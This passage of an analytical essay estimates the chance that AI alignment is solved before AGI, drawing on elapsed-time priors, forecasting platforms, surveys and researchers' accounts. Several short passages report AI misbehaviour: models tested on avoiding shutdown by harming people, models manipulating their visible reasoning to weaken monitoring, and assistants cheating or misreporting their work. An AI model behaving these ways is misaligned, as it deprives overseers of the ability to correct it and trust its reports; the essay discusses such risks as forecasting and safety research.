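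Growth also has to stop at some point, and then trials become rarer. Davidson calculates a 28% chance that AGI takes more than a million years if the number of AI researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Researcher-years leave out work done by AI systems, which can add to both kinds of research.

His third kind of trial, a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system, gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. It has no obvious counterpart for alignment, because it is much less clear that larger training runs bring an alignment solution closer. A calendar-year rule would need an effective age for AGI of about 91 in 2020, or 97 now, to give the same 15%. Combining that with an alignment age of 312 gives a 31% chance that alignment is solved first.

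### If no solution exists

Let u be the probability that alignment has no solution. We then multiply the probability that alignment is solved before AGI by 1 − u, so 53% becomes 48% if u is 10%, and 42% if u is 20%.

The value of u should be today's, which past failure has raised. In Davidson's calculation for AGI, a 20% starting chance that AGI is impossible rises after 64 years of failure to 23% if p is 1/300, but to 67% if p is 1/10. A long failure is more surprising if the problem looked easy, so it is stronger evidence that the problem is impossible. Davidson treats the 67% result as a reason to reject such high values of p.

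If alignment is counted from 2014, an initial 20% chance that no solution exists rises to 21% today if p is 1/300 and to 37% if p is 1/10. A forecaster who starts with p = 1/10 for alignment and keeps 1/300 for AGI gets a solved-first probability of 87% before allowing for the chance that no solution exists, and 55% afterwards. Starting with a higher p for alignment therefore raises the solved-first probability less than it seems to, because the higher p is, the more strongly the years without a solution suggest that there isn't one.

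AGI might also be impossible, and Davidson gives this an initial weight of 10% in his central case. If it is impossible, AGI cannot arrive before alignment is solved, but a solution would have no AGI to apply to.

### Whether a first trial means anything

People who doubt that AGI research had a clear first trial can point to the history of the electric light bulb. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced one. By the early nineteenth century people could make a metal strip glow, and when Edison later tested thousands of filament materials, each test may have had a similar chance of success. On this view, the chance of success is close to zero until the prerequisites exist and then rises steeply, so a model of repeated trials fits only the last stage.

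One reply is that we can choose p without identifying a first trial. With one virtual success, choosing p is the same as choosing a median wait of 1/p − 1 years. Davidson picked his value partly by asking how likely success was within 50 or 100 years, and people can have a view on that without deciding what counted as a trial in 1957. But he admits that without the trials there is no particular reason to choose this shape of distribution. He expects other reasonable shapes to change his estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, but a factor of two matters when estimating which problem is solved first. Halving alignment's effective age from 312 raises the probability that it is solved first to 64%, and doubling it lowers the probability to 41%.

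Another reply is to count elapsed time only from when success first became possible. Davidson suggests counting from 1966 if AGI had no chance of being developed in the field's first ten years. For alignment, that could mean counting from the first AI systems capable enough to test alignment methods on. With p at 1/300, the start date has little effect on the result. Even if we started counting for alignment today, the probability that it is solved before AGI arrives would still be 53%.

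These replies don't address the steep rise. Davidson says his framework could not express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. He recommends a different kind of distribution for anyone who is confident that AGI will arrive by a certain date. Many forecasters now hold this kind of belief, but with much earlier dates.

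## Racing the alignment prior against current AGI forecasts

Forecasters hold such beliefs because they have watched AI systems improve, and an elapsed-time prior does not account for that improvement. After 70 years of failure, the time-invariant rule gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within four years. In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, which pools predictions from the public, gave about 50% for their own definition of AGI. Moving from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by more than 17.

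The race can therefore take its AGI date from current forecasts and keep the elapsed-time prior for alignment, where direct evidence is much scarcer.

### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts its forecasts from a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group estimated its date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimated the current uplift at 2x. He guessed that the part above 1x doubles every five months and that Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1x would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

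Today's uplift is very uncertain. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found between 1.04x and 1.2x in one study, but thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April averaged 4x. If the real figure were 1.1x, the date would be only 17 months later. The doubling time matters more, since doubling it doubles the wait.

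The group also made forecasts from company revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete, and got similar dates, which it found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have leaned towards views they already held.

Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

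Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response, calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months before, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They say METR's assessment is the biggest single reason they moved their dates earlier.

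Outsiders cannot easily check that assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. He accepts that case anyway, partly because it agrees with what the companies had been saying.

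In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. On real work inside these companies, AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends predict, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier parts of a job. His data offer little evidence about Anthropic, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so both could be correct about the companies they describe.

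The disagreement over when AGI will arrive is mostly about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still place AGI decades apart, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to general ability.

### What each forecast is about

Metaculus has two questions on AGI. The weaker one requires a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder, this includes solving the maths section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of a difficult video game. The general AI question has four criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test whose judges are trying to expose the machine. In late October 2026, the median date was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the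 probability for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

Neither question requires a system to do every kind of mental work or to be as cheap as a person. A system could therefore meet the criteria for both before AGI arrives, if AGI means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as cheaply as a person.

These medians also change over time. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025. A year later it was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and it is now more than two years earlier than that. The site's forecasts also don't fit together well. Forecasters there expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would put it in January 2030, ten months before general AI. Medians of different questions need not add up, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence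 question, but a date that depends on such answers is only accurate to within a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system first exists.

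The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events, gave 2047. Without that assumption, the expert forecast implies only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is 80% of one half. Including the cases where AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 moves the median to roughly 2057.

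At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A company that reached this milestone would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown and several rival companies have supported him, so the real date could be later even if the forecast is right under that assumption. The group's timelines have shortened quickly. As recently as April, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder, a lesser milestone, was mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

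Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, the median expert in the institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task an AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

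Forecasts based on evidence can also be too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, but that date has passed and the question is still open. Todd's scores cover only 18 months, and someone who doubts that benchmarks measure general ability could accept all of them and still expect AGI in the 2050s.

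### The mixed race

Suppose that AGI will arrive in exactly t years, and that people have worked on alignment for a years without success. Alignment comes first if someone solves it within those t years. Under the time-invariant rule, the chance that nobody does is a / (a + t), so

solved-first probability = 1 − a / (a + t) = t / (a + t)

When the AGI arrival date t is known, the race integral gives the same result. The survival function of AGI arrival is 1 until t and 0 afterwards, so the integral equals the probability that alignment is solved before t.

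The odds that alignment comes first are t to a. The odds are even if AGI is as far in the future as the start of alignment research is in the past. This table applies the formula to three AGI dates and three ages for alignment. The last age, 312, is the effective age for a problem with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 12 years of failure.

| Age of alignment | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 6 years | AGI in 24 years |
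|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (counted from 2014) | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| 26 (counted from 2000) | 7% | 19% | 48% |
| 312 (effective age) | 0.6% | 1.9% | 7% |

The 24-year column corresponds to the expert panel's conditional median of 2050, while two years is a little later than Lifland and colleagues expect.

The base case measures elapsed time for alignment from 2000 and assumes AGI is six years away. The probability that alignment is solved first is then 6 / 32, or about 19%. With the same start date for alignment but an elapsed-time prior for AGI, the probability was 66%, so the whole drop comes from replacing that prior with a forecast.

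With current AGI forecasts, the chance that alignment is solved first depends heavily on the prior chosen for alignment. Over six years without a solution, alignment's hazard rate falls only from 3.8% to 3.1% a year, so the chance is close to six times today's annual rate. Using half an imaginary success, as the Jeffreys prior does, halves that rate and cuts the base case from 19% to 10%. Letting the hazard rate grow in proportion to time raises the base case to 34%. The same changes moved the estimate by at most four percentage points when AGI also had an elapsed-time prior.

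### An uncertain AGI date

Nobody knows t, so the formula has to be averaged over the possible dates. Using the average date instead gives too high an answer. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 24, and that the time spent on alignment is counted from 2000. The solved-first probabilities are 7% and 48%, which average to about 28%. The average date is 13 years away, which gives 33%.

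The gap arises because each extra year before AGI adds less to the chance of solving alignment first than the year before it did. Moving AGI from 13 years away to 24 adds 15 percentage points, while moving it from 13 to 2 subtracts 26. The function t / (a + t) is concave in t, and the average of a concave function is never higher than its value at the average input.

Published forecasts usually give a median, however, and using it as the AGI date can understate the chance that alignment is solved first. The Metaculus distribution for general AI has a long tail of late dates. A lognormal curve fitted to its quartiles, meaning one in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, has a median of four years and an average of about 11. With alignment counted from 2000, the formula gives 13% at the median and 31% at the average. Averaging the formula's result over the whole curve gives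 20%. A single date would have to be about six and a half years away to give the same answer, so the base case is a reasonable stand-in for the current Metaculus forecast even though its date is later than the Metaculus median.

The same calculation with the expert panel's dates, including its 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, gives a little over a one-half chance that alignment is solved first. If AGI arrives in 18 months, the formula gives about 5%. The choice of forecasters therefore matters more than any refinement of the averaging.

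Most of the probability that alignment is solved first also comes from late AGI dates. In the example with even odds on 2 and 24 years, 24 of the 28 percentage points come from the case where AGI is 24 years away. Someone who gives AGI a small but real chance of arriving in the 2050s will get much of their estimate from that chance.

### Is it fair to treat the two problems differently?

In the mixed race, the AGI forecast is based on benchmarks, staff surveys and an 11-week investigation, while the alignment forecast is based only on a count of years. The count of years gave AGI a chance of arriving soon that most current forecasters would call far too low, so it could be just as wrong about alignment. Evidence of alignment progress that multiplied the odds by 17, as the evidence on AGI has done, would raise the base case from 19% to about 80%.

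A forecaster should use the best information available about each problem, even if that means using different kinds of evidence for the two. The information about alignment may be poor, but if good evidence exists, leaving it out of the calculation is a mistake. Such evidence could lower the estimate as well as raise it. Lifland and colleagues, for example, think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.

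A recent result in mathematics gives a reason to distrust elapsed-time priors. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's AI system Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859, so a year earlier the time-invariant rule would have given it a 0.6% chance of being solved within a year. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT has completed a series of independent technical checks of the proof, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for it, has not yet accepted it.

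Settling one old conjecture would not refute the rule, which predicts that a few will be settled each year if there are several hundred of them. But Zvi reports in *AI #196* that further proofs followed quickly, which makes luck a weaker explanation. Mathematicians had gained a new tool, and a prior based only on elapsed time doesn't account for that. The same reasoning applies only partly to alignment, because the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and nobody has an equivalent way to check that an AI system more capable than its developers will do what they intend.

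The simplest evidence to add would be the amount of research. *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 Metaculus essay, looks at forecasts of the number of AI safety papers. There were 560 in the year to January 2022, and forecasters expected the yearly rate to at least double, on average, over a five-year period. The essay warns against reading too much into these counts, because some researchers don't publish and the keywords used to find papers go out of date. It also considers grants, but argues that money was not the field's main constraint. Papers and grants both measure effort, and a lot of effort could go into alignment without bringing a solution much closer.

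Coding uplift may also provide some evidence about alignment. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead suggests that poor alignment already limits how much AI systems help programmers, since an assistant that cheats or misreports its work needs constant checking. He thinks alignment could become the main bottleneck if it improves more slowly than technical skill. Uplift should then grow more slowly, so continued fast growth would be mild evidence that alignment is keeping up. This evidence would apply to today's systems, whose work people can still check, and much less to systems at least as capable as AGI.

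To forecast when alignment will be solved the way Kokotajlo forecasts Automated Coder, one would need a measure of alignment, its rate of improvement and the level that counts as solved. People disagree about whether the threshold for coding is 20x or 32x, but alignment has no agreed measure on which to set a threshold.

The formula can turn a forecaster's judgement into an age, meaning the number of years the problem has gone unsolved. If a forecaster thinks there is a probability p that someone solves alignment within t years, the matching age is t(1 − p) / p. A researcher who gives alignment a 40% chance within six years is treating it as a problem that people have failed to solve for 9 years, and one who gives it 10% is treating it as a problem that has lasted 54. The base case uses 26 years, so both researchers need a reason for using a different age. Some forecasters instead estimate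 directly the chance that alignment comes first, as Metaculus users have done for the control problem, which includes restraining AI systems as well as aligning them.

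## Published estimates of which comes first

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* estimate the chance that people will solve the control problem before anyone creates weak AGI. Their estimate fell from 10% in April 2022 to 1% by October 2024, when the median Metaculus date for weak AGI was April 2028. Later, with 212 forecasters, the median was still 1% but the mean was 4.5%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. All of these numbers predate 2026.

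The earlier formula for turning a forecast into an age shows what these forecasters believed about alignment itself. In April 2022, the median date for weak AGI was 2037, 15 years away, and a 10% chance of success in 15 years matches a problem that people have failed to solve for 135 years. In October 2024, a 1% chance in three and a half years matches an age of about 350 years, close to the effective age of 312 in the earlier tables. If the forecasters had kept to 135 years, the shorter time to AGI alone would have cut their estimate from 10% to 2.5%. So most of the fall probably came from AGI getting closer, and a smaller part from growing doubt about the control problem.

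### Apart Research's calculation

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a much more hopeful figure in 2022. Its post *Safety timelines* describes a London meeting where fourteen people drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for alignment. Very few had ever estimated a date for alignment. Those who offered one put it at 2037, 15 years away.

Apart turned this into a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 2027 and 2047. It then drew random alignment dates from that distribution and random AGI dates from Metaculus' forecast for weak AGI, and alignment came first in 58.73% of cases. The two decimal places overstate the estimate's precision, since a footnote describes the distribution as an illustration.

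If Apart used a forecast close to the one from April 2022, both dates had a median of 2037, and two symmetric curves would have given 50%. Apart's result is higher partly because the AGI forecast has a long tail of late dates, and partly because the bell curve for alignment included dates that had already passed. In mid-2022 those dates held about 7% of the curve's probability, and every draw from them counted as alignment being solved first. Removing those draws lowers the result to about 55%.

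In 2022, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance on nearly the same question. With AGI fixed at 2037, a bell curve with the same spread would give 10% only if the average alignment date were 2050. Apart's optimism therefore depends on a guess by a few people at one meeting. The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, which a commenter on the post thought very unlikely to be right.

The other inputs can be updated to the present while keeping the same guess about when alignment will be solved. If AGI arrives in August 2028, removing the part of the bell curve before late 2026, since nobody has solved alignment yet, leaves about a 5% chance that alignment comes first. The table repeats this calculation for other AGI dates and compares the results with the time-invariant Laplace's rule. September 2027 and November 2030 are the October 2026 Metaculus medians for weak and general AI.

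| AGI arrives | Apart's bell curve, given no solution by late 2026 | Time-invariant rule, counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 2% | 3% |
| August 2028 | 5% | 6% |
| November 2030 | 13% | 13% |
| Late 2032 (base case) | 22% | 19% |
| Late 2050 | 90% | 48% |

The two methods agree surprisingly well for early dates, although one starts from a bell curve and the other from a count of years. They diverge later because their hazard rates move in opposite directions. On the bell curve, the chance of solving alignment in a given year, if it is still unsolved, rises from 2.8% now to 18% in 2050. Under the time-invariant rule, it roughly halves over the same period. Anyone who uses a bell curve is assuming, intentionally or not, that alignment will almost certainly be solved within a few decades. This assumption hardly affects the answer if AGI is close, but matters a great deal if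 AGI is 24 years away.

### From the race to the risk

Apart also used the race to revise a probability of doom, meaning the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe. It started from a mean of 28.73% across 24 published estimates. It assumed that a solution would lead to human flourishing 90% of the time, and that the original risk would remain in the other 10%. For AGI arriving in a given year, this gives

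revised risk = original risk × (1 − 0.9 × chance that alignment is solved by that year)

If AGI arrives in 2037, Apart's curve gives a 50% chance that alignment is solved by then, and the risk falls from 28.73% to 15.8%. Averaging over all AGI dates with the 58.73% figure gives a risk of 13.5%. With the updated 5% figure, the risk falls only to about 27%.

This probably counts the benefit of alignment research twice. Apart admits in a footnote that many estimates of doom already take safety work into account, usually without saying so. Suppose the people behind the 28.73% had all lowered their estimates by assuming a 58.73% chance that alignment would come first. The formula then implies that they put the risk at about 61% if nobody solves alignment in time. Replacing 58.73% with 5% raises the overall risk to 58%. So the same list of estimates and the same 5% chance give either 27% or 58%,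 depending on whether the people on the list had already allowed for alignment being solved first.

The list's entries range from 0.00002% to 90%, with a median of about 10%, so a minority of very high numbers pulls up the mean. Some entries cover the period to 2070 and others have no end date. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that an early version of the list had taken his figure from a story about one particular way of building AGI. Paul Christiano's entry is closer to what the formula needs, because he gave 10% for a world with no safety work and 5% for a world with 20,000 people working on safety.

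More recent estimates of the risk without a solution also differ widely. According to Transformer, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. People who agree on the probability that alignment is solved first can therefore disagree about how much solving it first would reduce the risk. If the risk without a solution is Dalrymple's 8%, raising the solved-first probability in Apart's formula from the base case's 19% to 50% lowers the overall risk from 6.7% to 4.4%. If it is 61%, the same change lowers the overall risk from 51% to 34%.

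In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, close to the base case, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. If alignment comes first 19% of the time, and a solution removes all the risk, then an overall risk of 25% implies a risk of about 31% when AGI arrives first. The figure for AI alone is lower, because the question covered every cause of extinction. The respondents apparently expect that humanity will often avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment even if AGI arrives before alignment is solved.

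### A race against catastrophe

An essay submitted to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI risk includes the race between alignment and AGI in its model of that risk. Its author, who has taught modelling in health economics, began with a 2021 report by Carlsmith that estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. This gives the chance that all six happen, but leaves out the possibility that something else happens before the last step.

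The essay therefore keeps steps of this kind and adds clocks. Every move from one step to the next takes some amount of time, and three processes run against each other:

- An out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, once AI has been invented and the later steps have followed.
- People solve alignment so completely that the risk of an out-of-control AI falls to zero.
- An unrelated disaster comes first, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government.

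The author simulated this race thousands of times and recorded which process finished first, using dates from the author's 2022 survey of the AI risk community. Respondents gave a 17.8% chance of a catastrophe if AI is invented, including deliberate misuse, and a 9.7% chance of one from an out-of-control AI alone. Their median date was between 2054 and 2057 for the catastrophe, depending on how the question was asked, and 2060 for alignment.

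If only those medians are used, alignment always comes a few years after AGI. The simulation instead drew dates from the whole range of answers, so alignment sometimes came first. For example, if two independent dates follow bell curves with averages of 2055 and 2060 and standard deviations of 10 years, the date with the later average would still come first 36% of the time.

To isolate the effect of the clocks, the author fixed the probability of each step at its survey average and varied only the dates. The risk from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% without clocks to 6.7% with them. (The author calls this a 30% increase in risk at one point, but the figures show a decrease of just under a third.) The author notes that quite a lot of the lost probability moved to other disasters that came first, so alignment accounts for only part of the fall. In the model, alignment therefore prevented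 less than 32% of the catastrophes that an out-of-control AI would otherwise have caused.

The author also tried two extreme dates for the invention of AI, 2024 and 2070. Moving from the earlier date to the later one roughly halved the risk from an out-of-control AI, and each year of delay added about 0.1% to the chance of a good outcome. The author doubted that the model was good enough to support the 0.1% figure, but was more confident that the clocks matter less when catastrophe is expected soon. Few of the alignment dates in the survey come before an early catastrophe.

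The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. It treats alignment as a single event that takes time, although the real constraint could be money or expertise, and the solution could come in several parts. It leaves out the possibility that governments will change the funding for alignment research as the danger becomes clearer. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and the survey did not ask people to assume a catastrophe by 2070, the cut-off that Open Philanthropy had set for the arrival of AI. Respondents who gave no date for alignment were counted as believing that it is impossible. An experimental version also counted inventing a reliable test for whether an AI is aligned as a win, because such a test might persuade governments to ban unsafe systems. This moved a lot of probability from catastrophe to alignment, but the main results exclude it.

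Only one survey respondent expected alignment to be solved before AI is invented, whereas about 20% clearly expected it to be solved before a catastrophe. Most of the hope in the essay comes from the possibility that alignment is solved after AI is invented but before a catastrophe.

### How much researchers think is done

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a spring 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI. They also doubted that current research covers the range of plausible approaches.

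Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so short timelines cannot explain their pessimism. But they believed their colleagues expected AGI that soon, which is a reason to distrust casual reports of what the field thinks. The survey is limited as a forecast because someone who disagrees that the field is "on track" might put the chance of solving alignment before AGI at 40% or at 1%. The sample is also a limitation, since almost all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, and only about 40% had worked in the field for two years or more.

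Researchers inside the AI companies have since reported progress. *Alignment is not solved* describes automated auditing, in which one AI puts another in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could avoid by harming people, and a third judges its behavior. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved substantially over six months of 2025, and the newest models from OpenAI and Google improved too. He is much less satisfied with progress on supervising AI on tasks where nobody can reliably say what a good answer is, which Anthropic worked on for a good part of 2025 with little success.

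Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a more worried account from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. He considers GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model at the time, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main ways of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. This is becoming less reliable because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. If that continues, researchers could improve alignment and still find it harder to tell whether they had succeeded.

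None of these accounts includes an estimate of the fraction of the problem that remains. One researcher attempted such an estimate in early 2026, using a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. The researcher compared alignment with these problems by person-years of work. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million. Alignment has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 since 2001, with a central estimate of about 10,000.

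The researcher then compared how far the other projects had got after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached that total around 1950, when landing on the Moon still seemed generations away. The researcher judged that alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry was, and guessed that it is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if you exclude the routine work that AI might soon take over.

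The field has grown by roughly 20% a year. At that rate, the total work done multiplies by about 2.5 in five years, so alignment would be 25% done by early 2031 and complete in late 2038. On the more generous count, it would be 50% done by early 2031 and complete in early 2035. Apart's meeting produced a date between these, 2037. If the field grew by 50% a year, the dates would be late 2033 and late 2031.

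At 20% growth, alignment would be finished within the base case's six years only if it were already at least a third done. The researcher is fairly sure that it is less than 40% done, and the essay's guesses of 10% and 20% are both below a third. On this approach, the probability that alignment is solved first is the chance that more than a third of the work is already done.

The inputs are very rough. Most of the person-year counts came from language models, and some of their ranges for alignment did not overlap. The researcher calls the 10% a "gut feeling". A commenter objected that a year of research now produces more than a year did in the nineteenth century, and the researcher answered that the guess already reflects the pace of the last five years. More seriously, person-years are a poor guide if alignment needs a new idea more than it needs labour. Mathematicians have put only 3,000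 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP without settling it. The researcher thinks alignment will be more like air safety, with many layers of precautions and patient testing, but cannot rule out that it mainly needs a new idea.

### Finish lines and definitions

Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from their different deadlines for alignment. The table holds each belief about alignment fixed and changes only the deadline. It uses the time-invariant rule and the 2022 survey's dates for catastrophe, which are now old. Many of the respondents would probably give earlier dates today.

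| Alignment has to come before | Years away | Chance, with alignment aged 26 | Chance, with effective age 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI (September 2027) | 0.8 | 3% | 0.3% |
| AGI in the base case | 6 | 19% | 1.9% |
| Catastrophe (about 2055) | 29 | 53% | 9% |

Someone who gives 3% and someone who gives 53% may therefore agree about alignment. The catastrophe line suits a person who wants to know whether humanity survives, as long as research can continue safely after AGI arrives. If an AGI could quickly make itself impossible to correct, the useful time for research ends when it arrives or soon after. When Metaculus forecasters gave their 10% in 2022, the site's median forecast for the time between the first AGI and superintelligence was only about six months.

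The meaning of "solved" varies just as much. Apart proposed a test in which 15 recognised experts judge whether a method would make transformative AI increase human flourishing. Their average confidence must exceed a threshold of 75%, 85% or 95%, and a solution could pass at 75% years before it passed at 95%. The contest essay requires the risk of an out-of-control AI to fall to zero, though its author concedes that people might settle for a small, known risk comparable to that of nuclear war. The Metaculus question covers the broader control problem, which should make success easier, but forecasters also have to account for the chance that people won't recognise the solution in time.

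By Pachocki's demanding standard, future systems must keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them, and in situations unlike those they met in training. Leike argues that people can aim lower. They need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, which can then work out how to align superintelligence. Leike's definition could bring forward the date when alignment is solved, but probably not to a time long before AGI, because an AI that matches human alignment researchers would already be close to matching people at most other mental work.

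## When the two dates have common causes

The race formulas treat the alignment date and the AGI date as independent. The discussion under Apart's post lists several reasons to doubt this. New ways of thinking about AGI could lead to new approaches to alignment, and progress on alignment could lead to progress on AGI. AI systems could also do alignment research themselves, an effect large enough to need its own model.

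Separate forecasts of when alignment will be solved and when AGI will arrive, however good, don't determine the probability that alignment is solved first, because they don't show how likely each pair of dates is.

### What two separate forecasts can settle

Medical trials have the same problem. A trial shows how treated and untreated people fare, but nobody is in both groups, so it can't show how often the treatment helps the person who takes it. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, call this probability "inestimable" and put limits on it instead. A trial can estimate the chance that a treated person does better than a different, untreated person. The independent race formula likewise compares the alignment date in one possible history with the AGI date in another, but we want to know the order of the two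 dates within the same history.

Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, illustrate the limits with an invented trial in which everyone scores 0, 1 or 2. Half of untreated people score 2, and 70% of treated people score 0. The share of people whose score the treatment lowers from 2 to 0 can't be more than 50%, because only half would have scored 2 without it. It must be at least 20%, because groups of 50% and 70% overlap by at least 20%. The trial is consistent with any share in between.

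The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked for the best such limits on the sum of any two uncertain quantities, and Makarov published the answer in 1982. The Makarov bounds apply here because they also work for differences, and alignment comes first when the alignment date minus the AGI date is below zero.

To find the lower bound, pick any future year and compare the chance that alignment has a solution by then with the chance that AGI has arrived by then. If the alignment chance is higher, the gap is made up of histories in which alignment has a solution and AGI has not arrived. Alignment must therefore come first at least that often. With alignment counted from 2000 and AGI from 1956, the gap is widest after about 43 years, in 2069, when the two chances are 62.1% and 37.9%. So the solved-first probability is at least 24%. For any ages a and b, with b the larger, the same calculation gives

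lowest possible solved-first probability = (√b − √a) / (√b + √a)

The upper bound on the chance that alignment is solved first is 100%. Under the time-invariant rule, the younger problem has the better chance of success by every future date, so we can pair every AGI date with an earlier alignment date. For example, the time left until alignment is solved could always be 26/70 of the time left until AGI. Each separate forecast would stay the same, and alignment would always come first.

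If the two dates are independent, the chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives is 66%, but the two elapsed-time priors are compatible with anything from 24% to 100%. Zhang and Richardson show that narrowing such bounds requires knowing more than the two distributions. The pairing that gives 24% isn't far-fetched. In about a quarter of histories, alignment is solved early and AGI arrives very late, and in the rest, AGI arrives slightly before alignment is solved. For instance, an alignment solution 26 years from now would be paired with AGI a little over 24 years from now. Something like this could happen if AGI usually helped people solve alignment soon after it arrived.

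With current AGI forecasts, the bounds are lower but still wide. Suppose again that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 24, and count the elapsed time for alignment from 2000. If the two dates are independent, alignment has a 28% chance of coming first. There is a 41% chance that someone solves alignment between the two possible AGI dates, and in those cases alignment comes first only if AGI arrives late. If AGI always arrives early in those cases, the overall chance that alignment comes first is 7%, and if it always arrives late, 48%. For the lognormal curve fitted to the Metaculus forecast for general AI, independence gives 20%, and the bounds run from almost zero to about 54%.

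If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly six years, the base case's 19% would not depend on any link between the two dates, because a fixed date can't vary with anything else. The links matter more when the AGI date is less certain.

### Unknown rates that rise and fall together

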